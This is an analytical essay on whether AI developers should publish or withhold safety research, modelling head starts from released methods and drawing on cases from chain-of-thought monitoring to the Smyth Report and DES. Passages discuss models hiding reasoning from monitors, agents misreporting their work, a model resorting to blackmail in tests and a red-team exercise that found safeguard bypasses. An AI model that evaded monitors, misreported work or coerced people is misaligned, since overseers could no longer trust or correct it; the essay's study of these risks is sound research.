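A few people may steal methods. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device about two days after someone installed it, and meetings in the room often covered proprietary research. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, not with stealing trade secrets, and they haven't yet proved the charge. Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reported that OpenAI said it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Still, a recording of researchers discussing an idea could reveal how it works.

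In an earlier case involving far more material, prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with taking trade secrets while he secretly worked for two Chinese start-ups. He allegedly uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The charges concerned the data centres Google used to train models, so the case is better evidence of how long a theft can go unnoticed than of how quickly training methods leak.

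Secrecy doesn't seem to have kept the number of frontier developers small. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* noted that almost everything about the basic design and training of language models had been public a few years earlier, but that developers now kept a growing number of trade secrets. It added that the number of developers at or near the frontier had still grown, even though a training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Either secrets spread quickly, or developers can do without each other's secrets.

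AI systems may soon make secrets even less durable. In a talk published in November 2026, Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said that confidentiality would become a less effective defence. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a short summary of a Japanese column about the talk, gives the columnist's own reason, which is that companies could use AI to reach the same technology independently. The summary doesn't say which secrets AI systems would find first. They will probably do best on problems where they can test an answer quickly, such as making training cheaper, and less well on questions that nobody has thought to ask.

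Four months is a reasonable guess for a method like the honesty method, which solves a problem every developer has and has effects that customers can see. Two or eight months would also fit the evidence. For an unexpected finding with no visible effect on a product, a year or more is plausible, but there is much less evidence for any particular number.

### How fast methods improve

A 1.25-fold gain means more in a field that takes a year to improve by that much than in one that takes a month. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. In December 2025, Epoch published an estimate of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty.

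Much of this progress seems to come from very few ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations one at a time and found that most had contributed little. They attributed most of the gain they could explain to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which most language models now use.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power, which suggests that a method's gain can depend on scale. A safety team might measure a gain of 1.1 on a small model and publish the result as harmless, while a rival that trains much larger models gets a gain of 1.5. The reverse can also happen, since many improvements seen on small models disappear on large ones.

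The annual rates are averages over many models and don't describe a typical paper. If a few ideas account for most of the progress, most papers must improve efficiency much less than the average suggests. That supports both Millidge's claim that an ordinary safety paper won't matter much and Hobbhahn and Chan's warning against trusting a record of harmless papers.

### What a head start is worth

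Suppose methods across the field improve by a factor of *g* a year, so that after *t* years developers need *gᵗ* times less computing power for the same performance. A method with a compute-efficiency gain of *m* is worth the time that the field would take to improve by *m*. Setting *gᵗ* equal to *m* gives

*t* = ln *m* / ln *g* years.

For a gain of 1.1 and *g* at 3, this is 0.0953/1.0986 = 0.087 years, or about 32 days. With *g* at 6 it is about 19 days, because the field would make the same improvement sooner. For the honesty method, which has a gain of 1.25, the figure is about 74 days with *g* at 3 and 45 days with *g* at 6.

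A rival gets this head start soon after publication, but it lasts only until the rival would have found the method anyway. After that, the rival's only remaining gain from the release is the extra research it did in the meantime. More efficient methods make extra research possible because they let a developer run more experiments on the same chips and use stronger models to help with the work.

To estimate how much extra research this allows, suppose that research speed rises as effective compute to the power 0.4. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Under this assumption, doubling effective compute makes research 2⁰·⁴ = 1.32 times as fast, not twice as fast, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If rediscovery takes *T* days, the extra research is worth

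(*m*⁰·⁴ − 1) × *T* days.

If *m* is 1.1 and *T* is four months, the rival does research 3.9% faster and stays about 5 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If *m* is 2 and *T* is a year, it does research 32% faster and stays about 117 days ahead.

| Compute-efficiency gain | Rediscovery time | Initial head start, *g* = 3 | Initial head start, *g* = 6 | Gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
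| 1.02 | 2 months | 7 days | 4 days | half a day |
| 1.1 | 4 months | 32 days | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1.25 (the honesty method) | 4 months | 74 days | 45 days | 11 days |
| 2 | 4 months | 230 days | 141 days | 39 days |
| 2 | 1 year | 230 days | 141 days | 117 days |

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since the gains are invented, the rediscovery times are guesses informed by the lags between models, and the exponent of 0.4 is an assumption. The lasting gain from the honesty method would be about 6 days with an exponent of 0.2 and about 24 days with an exponent of 0.8. The calculation also assumes that the method works equally well for the rival and doesn't overlap with anything the rival already uses. Both assumptions make the estimate too high for most real methods.

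The column for the initial head start matters most if the worry is that a rival will overtake a careful company in the next few months. People worried about when the world will reach a dangerous level of AI, several years from now, will care more about the column for the part of the head start that lasts, which is much smaller.

### Why a few large results matter most

Suppose a group of companies publishes 100 safety results. Ninety-five have a gain of 1.02 and would take rivals two months to find. Four have a gain of 1.1 and would take four months. One has a gain of 2 and would take a year. The lasting effects on a single rival add up to about 46 days for the 95 small results, 19 for the four medium ones and 117 for the large one, which is nearly two-thirds of the total.

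Even a company deciding about only one result may not know how large the gain is. Suppose it gives a 95% chance to a gain of 1.05 with a rediscovery time of four months, and a 5% chance to a gain of 2 with a rediscovery time of a year. The likely case adds about 2.3 days to the expected effect, and the unlikely case adds about 5.8 days. A company that considered only the likely case would miss most of the expected effect.

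The large results dominate partly because a result's lasting effect is its size multiplied by the time rivals would need to rediscover it. A doubling that rivals would find in four months adds 39 lasting days, a third of what it would add if they needed a year. The most worrying results are therefore both powerful and unexpected, like the theory of information in the earlier discussion of Millidge's essay. RLHF may have had a large effect, but if Christiano is right that others would soon have developed it for their products, its lasting effect was smaller than one might expect from its fame.

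These are still gains for one rival, and the frontier may move much less. Suppose the rival has as many chips as the leader and is four months behind only because of its methods. If *g* is 3, a release puts the rival ahead only if the method's gain is more than 3^(1/3), or about 1.44. The honesty method would cut the rival's lag from 122 days to 48, and the frontier would not move unless the leader sped up. A method with a gain of 2 would put the rival about 108 days ahead.

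A closer rival needs much less help to overtake the leader. When the company led by only 1.25 to 1.2, the rival was about 14 days behind, so the honesty method moved the frontier by about 61 days. The gap between the two leading developers therefore matters more than the four-month lag of open-weight models. If several companies are nearly level and each has different secrets, even modest releases can push the frontier forward. If all of them publish, each can combine everyone's methods.

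### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume research continues at about its historical speed. By late 2026, there was serious evidence that AI systems were speeding up research inside at least one company. METR, the testing group that Christiano had advised, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

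Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that any of these might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up, though it was very unsure of this figure.

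AI agents have also become better at the work needed to turn a published training method into a stronger model. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve an open-weight model through further training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026, and that by August an agent system called Locus had reached 44.7%. With more computing power, Locus trained models that together beat the official, human-trained version of a small Qwen model. Success with a model that small doesn't show that agents could do the same at the frontier, where experiments cost far more.

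Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Progress becomes self-sustaining only if research speeds up faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the efficiency of methods triples every year, and so doubles in about 230 days. With the exponent of 0.4, that doubling makes research 1.32 times as fast. If the next doubling requires 20% more research, because the easy ideas have gone, it will take 230 × 1.2/1.32 = 209 days and progress will accelerate. If it requires 50% more, it will take about 262 days and progress will slow, unless developers keep adding chips and staff.

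METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in methods, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review. People at Anthropic told METR that AI still mostly assisted researchers, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

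There are also reasons to doubt that progress has doubled in speed. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much models have improved at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. IFP noted that Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also suggested that completely automating AI research might only sustain the existing trend.

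Epoch and METR could both be right, because METR included models that the public hadn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that someone looking only at public models could see a jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace, but he thought the internal models ruled out that interpretation. Much of the argument for acceleration therefore depends on a small number of unreleased models from a single company, which outsiders can't test.

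### How faster research changes the estimate

If AI doubles the speed of research at every developer, methods will improve by a factor of 9 a year instead of 3, and a 1.1-fold gain will be worth about 16 days of progress instead of 32. If rivals also rediscover the method twice as fast, secrecy will delay them for less time, and the lasting effect of a release will fall from about 5 days to 2.4.

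However, the exponent may rise above 0.4 as AI systems do more of the research, because a method that makes them cheaper to run also gives the developer more researchers. If it rose to 0.8, the lasting effect of the small result would rise back to about 5 days. A doubling that rivals would then find in six months would add about 135 days, more than the 117 it added when they needed a year. Progress would also be twice as fast during those days, so safety researchers would have less time to respond to each new level of capability.

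AI probably shortens the time needed to use a published method more than the time needed to rediscover it. Agents can read a paper, write the code and test the idea on a small model without occupying a research team. Rediscovery still requires a person or agent to look for the right thing. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. That suggests AI systems can already find some safety results on their own, at least once a person has set the problem.

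The speed-up may also be uneven. If the leader's internal models double its research speed while rivals continue at the old pace, rivals won't rediscover its methods any sooner, and the leader will find new ones faster than they can catch up. Each release will then save rivals more days than it would if everyone sped up together. It would mainly help them stay competitive with the leader.

Anthropic had to make this kind of decision about the METR report. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

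A rough calculation shows why the company might worry. Suppose the full report would have let a rival capture a fifth of Anthropic's extra speed for four months before the rival worked out the rest by itself. Anthropic's extra speed is 90% of the old pace, so the rival would do research 18% faster and gain about 22 days, twice the lasting effect of the honesty method. If the rival could capture only a fiftieth, it would gain about 2 days.

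The smaller figure is plausible for developers far from the frontier, since a company without very strong internal models has little use for a guide to using them. It could also be right for OpenAI, which has strong models and says it is making good progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The report would have helped most if some developer had models nearly as strong as Anthropic's but was using them badly. McCandlish may know whether such a developer exists. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to withhold the details, so its decision is weak evidence that publishing them would have sped anyone up by much.

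## What secrecy costs safety work

If the company keeps its honesty method secret, rivals get no head start, but the secrecy can also harm safety work. Other developers go on selling models that the method would have made more honest. Outsiders can't find mistakes in the method, and other teams spend time looking for a method that already exists.

These losses depend partly on how long rediscovery takes. Suppose a rival's agents do a million programming jobs a month and misreport their work in 5% of them, and the honesty method would cut this to 1%. If the rival needs four months to find the method, secrecy leads to 160,000 extra false reports. If six researchers work on the problem for those four months, the rival also spends 24 person-months on it, when copying a published method might have taken two. A rival that never looks for the method wastes no work on rediscovery, but its agents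 keep misreporting 5% of their jobs.

### From a published warning to a company's practice

Companies seldom explain where a practice came from, so it is hard to show that publishing a safety result changed what another developer did. One of the better-documented cases concerns models that write out their reasoning before they act or answer. In July 2025, 41 researchers from AI companies, universities, non-profits and the British government published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper pointed out that an automated monitor can read a model's written reasoning and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Models that cheat on a task have sometimes written plainly that they are about to do so.

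Korbak and colleagues thought this opportunity might not last. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, that reasoning may become a less faithful record of how it reaches decisions. They asked frontier developers to build tests of how easily people or monitors can spot warning signs in a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release a model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy it.

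OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on September 29, 2026. One was that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not be able to see its step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This fits the warning in Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, but the paper can't be shown to have caused it, because OpenAI may have been following its own findings. Korbak and colleagues based their warning about grading a model's reasoning largely on research that OpenAI had published earlier that year. Six of the paper's 41 authors worked at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

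OpenAI's guideline is stricter than the advice in the paper by Korbak and colleagues, who didn't ask for a ban on grading a model's reasoning. They thought such grading might turn out to make models much safer, and warned that a firm promise never to do it could rule out better methods.

OpenAI's reporting is closer to what the paper requested. In March 2026, the company began publishing a measure of how well a model can deliberately control its written reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything from a monitor. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. The following month, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the data from OpenAI's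 own tests, along with code other developers can use. By November, the company was testing how easily it could monitor models during training and before deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The paper's influence on other researchers is easier to trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), published three months later, cites it as a reason for the work and proposes two inexpensive measures, including how easy the reasoning is to read. Such work could help any developer follow the advice. The best evidence that publication had changed a company's practice would be a developer with none of the 41 authors on its staff adopting the advice and giving the paper as its reason.

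The advice to stop grading a model's reasoning may also spread more slowly than the honesty method, which has commercial value. A developer that follows the advice gives up one possible way to improve the model and gains little it can sell. Monitoring the reasoning may also become less useful, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way. Without a published warning, though, a developer might keep grading the reasoning and lose a useful safeguard before learning that it had one.

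### What outsiders can check

OpenAI disclosed that, against its own policy, it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. Its researchers found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, but they couldn't rule out effects that are difficult to measure. OpenAI's evidence was then reviewed by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

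That is one reviewer's judgement, and it mostly supported OpenAI, but it also shows why a company might prefer not to disclose an accident. If news of the accident alone would have raised the reviewer's estimate of the risk by 10 points, OpenAI's evidence cut that increase to 2 points. If OpenAI had kept the accident secret, the estimate wouldn't have risen.

The debate over step-by-step grading is a better example of researchers correcting a safety claim. Two years after OpenAI researchers called this method safer, Korbak and colleagues cited their work when warning that such training might make a model's reasoning less trustworthy. The warning didn't show that the earlier claim was wrong, and it was only partly outside scrutiny because some of Korbak's colleagues worked at OpenAI. But researchers at other organisations could join the argument because the original paper was public. It would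 be much stronger evidence if outsiders had repeated a company's safety experiment and got a different result.

Publishing a result doesn't always let people check it. In late 2026, OpenAI released figures showing how its models had improved on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It hoped this would help developers agree on a common measure of progress. But OpenAI had calculated the figures with its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can sometimes find more with access to a company's internal systems than by reading its papers. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October 2026.

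### The red-team report that the government kept

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence. The researchers tested Meta's Llama model, a platform for building AI models, a program that generates video avatars, and a security product. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards.

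NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was opposition to diversity programmes. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. All of these sources were anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

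All three losses probably followed, although nobody has measured them. The companies had representatives at the exercise and could have started fixing their own products, but other developers whose models had the same weaknesses didn't get the report. The researchers also found that some categories in NIST's own framework for managing AI risks were too vague to use, which anyone relying on the framework would have benefited from knowing. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan calling for this kind of testing, so officials may pay for some of the same work again.

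A full list of 139 working attacks could help someone misuse the systems, especially Llama, which Meta can't recall. But NIST could have withheld the details of each attack and still published the kinds of weakness and the problems with its framework. Keeping these secret harmed safety and did almost nothing to slow algorithmic progress, because a rival would learn little from them about training a stronger model.

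### How much companies publish

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their safety research they withhold, but researchers have counted some of what they publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems less likely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and included a paper if a company had published it on its site or if its first author worked there. They found 80 and put each in the category that fitted it best:

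| Area of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF and scalable oversight | 31 |
| Working out how models compute their outputs | 19 |
| Making models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | 9 |
| Measuring or reducing power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designing systems to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
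| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The count leaves out anything the companies shared only as a blog post or kept to themselves. It is also more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated it for a later period.

Delaney and colleagues gave several reasons why a company might not publish. A result that makes models both safer and more capable could help competitors or foreign governments. Delaney's group thought companies were especially likely to withhold research on resisting attacks, because it could help the attackers. Sometimes researchers just don't want to write a paper.

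They also asked why companies do safety research. It can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Human-feedback research does all three, which may help explain why it tops the list. They expected companies to keep neglecting deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems and new designs that are safe from the start, unless someone else paid for the work. Withholding a finding in one of these areas might therefore set safety work back more than usual.

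### The argument over safety hoarding

The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* calls withholding important safety research for commercial gain "safety hoarding". Its writer was confident that frontier developers kept some safety research to themselves, but much less sure why. He or she thought innocent reasons, such as a lack of time or improvements too small to write up, probably explained most of the withholding.

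The writer suggested several less innocent motives for withholding safety results. A company might want customers to think it is the only safe choice, or it might expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply. If it has found a safety method that is too expensive to use, publishing the method would lead people to ask why the company isn't using it. Publishing a problem without a solution also looks bad. One person in the discussion recalled that Anthropic attracted hostile news coverage after reporting that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests.

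Current and former employees give differing accounts of how much safety work AI companies publish. A former OpenAI engineer wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. An OpenAI researcher said that most of the company's research relevant to extinction risk was published, but acknowledged that other staff might feel more pressure not to publish. A former colleague had met resistance on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers told the writer that staff were largely free to publish, though teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort.

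Companies seem to have become stricter about publishing over time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the change at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, when they began selling products. The closed-door post cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If rivals need about four months to find a method like the honesty method, a six-month embargo removes most of the benefit of publishing it, because they will have repeated the work before the paper appears.

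The self-driving car industry may show where secrecy leads. In a 2025 interview study described in the post, people in the industry treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One complained that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area kept sending out cars to collect the same data. But carmakers have an unusually strong reason to guard what they know about safety, because regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road. AI developers face much weaker rules, so this reason applies less to them.

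One reply was that customers might not reward a company for being the only safe one. Customers care whether a model leaks their data or deletes their files, but the risk of a global catastrophe falls on everyone, whichever company they buy from. On this view, companies have a commercial reason to hoard methods that prevent ordinary failures, but not methods that prevent only catastrophes. The honesty method prevents ordinary failures, as do many methods that would also help prevent catastrophes.

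Another commenter thought that scalable oversight makes up a large part of companies' safety research and is so useful for capabilities that companies probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. The post's writer agreed that such dual-use results were hard to deal with and had no good answer, but suggested that a trusted intermediary might judge which details were safe to share.

The count by Delaney and colleagues fits the first half of that reply, since human feedback was the largest category. It is harder to reconcile with the second half, because that category might have been small if companies withheld their most useful safety work by default. But nobody knows how much they held back. If they published 31 papers out of 40, the commenter would be wrong about that period, but if they published 31 out of 200, the commenter would probably be right.

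The post also describes two possible benefits of secrecy. A company that has to work out a safety method for itself may understand it better and apply it more carefully. It also has fewer people free to make its models more capable. Anyone who wants AI to slow down could count some of the 24 person-months as a gain if the researchers would otherwise have worked on capabilities, but any time they would have spent on another safety problem is a loss.

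### Sharing in private

A company could avoid some of these losses by sharing its results with a few others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Each had its models checked by a well-equipped outsider without having to explain how it had trained them, because the tests were on finished models. Such tests provide outside scrutiny, but they don't give a rival techniques like the honesty method.

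In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that, from what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover ways of fixing these problems. One commenter wanted to know how many staff the forum had and whom they answered to before deciding whether it deserved support.

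In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that Lehane compared the collaboration to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the three companies also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

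The companies don't yet seem to have learned very much about each other through this cooperation. InfoCom reported that when OpenAI called for common safety standards at the end of November, it cited its own pause in training as an example of a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Companies that don't know each other's standards are unlikely to be exchanging their best training methods.

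If the three companies started exchanging methods, they would avoid much of the lost adoption and duplicated work that secrecy causes, at least among the companies whose models are probably the most dangerous. But the exchange would also cause much of the acceleration that secrecy is supposed to prevent, since the three may well be about equally advanced and have different secrets. Sharing the honesty method only among themselves would keep it from developers further behind, who would mostly have used it to catch up.

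Those developers would also lose the most on safety. The three in September didn't include Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies or smaller firms that adapt open-weight models. A small firm might never find the honesty method that a strong laboratory might find in a few months. A former OpenAI employee told the post's writer that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, but the writer doubted that they would reach laboratories in China that way.

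University and independent researchers are also left out, so they have to guess what the companies are doing. They may repeat finished work, or avoid an important problem because they wrongly assume a company is already working on it. The post suggested giving them more access to models under confidentiality agreements. That would let them find more mistakes, but if the agreements stopped them from publishing, other researchers would still have to guess.

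## What happened when other fields released secret research

Any estimate of how a release would affect AI progress rests on a few years of evidence. Governments and scientists in other fields have much longer experience with results that could protect people but also help a rival or an attacker. Their best-documented decisions concern the atomic bomb, the locks that prevent its unauthorised use, the design of ciphers, and a dangerous strain of bird flu.

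### The Smyth Report

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a technical history of the atomic bomb project. Its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, chaired Princeton's physics department and had written most of it earlier that year. President Truman gave the final approval, according to *Security Classification of Information*, and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, had already agreed to publication on Britain's behalf.

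Smyth described how uranium atoms split, which ways of producing bomb material the Americans had tried, and which had worked. He left out the design of the plutonium bomb and much of the chemistry and engineering. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to give scientists an official account they could discuss and to keep them from saying anything beyond it. In his foreword, quoted in OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, he told readers that "no requests for additional information should be made" and threatened penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or obtained more.

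Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from written rules. They could include a fact if competent scientists generally knew it already or could deduce it from public knowledge and the news that the project had succeeded, or if a group of 15 could discover it in a college laboratory within a year. A company could apply this last test, of rediscovery time, to the honesty method by asking how long a small team at a rival would need to discover it.

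The release rules favoured physics, because physicists had published a lot about fission before the war, while the project's chemists and engineers had done most of their work in secret. Readers got the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone, which shows that selective release can mislead people even when every published sentence is true. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* credits Smyth with creating the defining myth of the Atomic Age.

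Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, by early 1946. Soviet scientists learned from it which methods had worked on an industrial scale, so they could worry less about choosing a dead end. An early American edition mentioned that waste products had unexpectedly poisoned the reactors and nearly stopped them from running. The Americans cut this from a later edition, but the Russian translators put it back. By comparing the two editions, Soviet scientists could also see that the Americans thought the problem was important.

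It is hard to say how much time Smyth's report saved the Soviet Union, because spies had already passed it atomic secrets. John Cairncross, private secretary to the British minister Lord Hankey in 1940, passed on the atomic reports that reached Hankey's office, according to the Nuclear Museum. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. If the spying saved only two or three years, Smyth's report alone probably saved much less.

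The book did have one advantage over stolen documents, because Soviet managers could give it to thousands of engineers rather than a few trusted people. But it didn't answer all the Soviets' questions, and in November 1945 a Soviet physicist went to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, who had advised the American project. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* argues that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, prepared the interrogation himself. Bohr gave his visitor a copy of Smyth's book and said little that wasn't already in it.

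That same month, Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for declassifying the rest. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, sorted the information by whether the government should release it immediately, release it later, or keep it secret. They thought secrecy could protect a lead for a few years, but that in the long run the country's security depended on vigorous science, which needed openness. By that reasoning, someone who expects superintelligent AI within a year or two has much more reason to keep secrets than someone who expects it in 2050. The committee's own reports stayed classified until the 1970s, according to FAS's *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

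### Locks for other countries' bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries. The United States had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders.

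Sharing the locks was risky because anyone who studied one closely could learn how the weapon worked, and perhaps how to defeat the locks on American weapons. A lock is useless if a thief can cut it out and wire around it, so American engineers built later versions deep into the weapon's circuits. Of the historical cases, this one most resembles the honesty method.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both technology and politics affect which nuclear safety and security devices countries share. A government can describe the idea behind a simple device in general terms, but a complex device requires detailed explanations and practical help, which expose more secrets and require more trust between the engineers on each side.

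In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know that locks for nuclear weapons existed, what they did and why a nuclear power would want them, partly by describing them in public. They kept the circuits secret. The disclosure was still useful because Soviet engineers already knew how to build bombs and could design locks to fit them.

Officials were less willing to share the devices themselves. They turned down a Chinese request in the 1990s and decided against giving the locks to Pakistan after 2001, partly because they feared exposing the design of American weapons. They did give Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, which didn't require opening a warhead. Some Pakistanis didn't want American locks anyway, because they worried that the locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable the weapons. Pakistan later said it had developed its own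 locks, but outsiders can't check how good they are.

A general description of a lock is unlikely to have helped the Soviet Union build more powerful bombs, and there is no sign that it did. It is less clear whether the description made Soviet weapons safer, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control over them.

A company could likewise describe the idea behind the honesty method but withhold the reward design and the code. But that idea would itself help a rival build a more capable model, whereas the idea of a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A strong rival could probably also work out the details. Publishing an idea while withholding its details therefore works well only when the danger is in the details.

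### The cipher that IBM wouldn't explain

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher, but nobody explained why the designers had chosen its eight lookup tables, which replace each small group of bits with another. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained the choice in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

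The team had built the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that had not yet appeared in any public paper. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes. DES combines message bits with secret key bits, giving 0 if two bits match and 1 if they don't. If two pieces of message are 1010 and 1001 and the key is 0110, the results are 1100 and 1111. The results differ only in their last two bits, just as the original pieces did. The difference stays the same with any key, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

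The lookup tables then change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and the attacker looks for a pattern of differences that has a fair chance of surviving most of them. The IBM team chose tables that made every such pattern unlikely. The best one survives two rounds with a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The attack needs this two-round pattern to survive six times in a row, for 12 rounds in total, which has a probability of about 1 in 160 trillion. The attacker would therefore need the target machine to encrypt roughly 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

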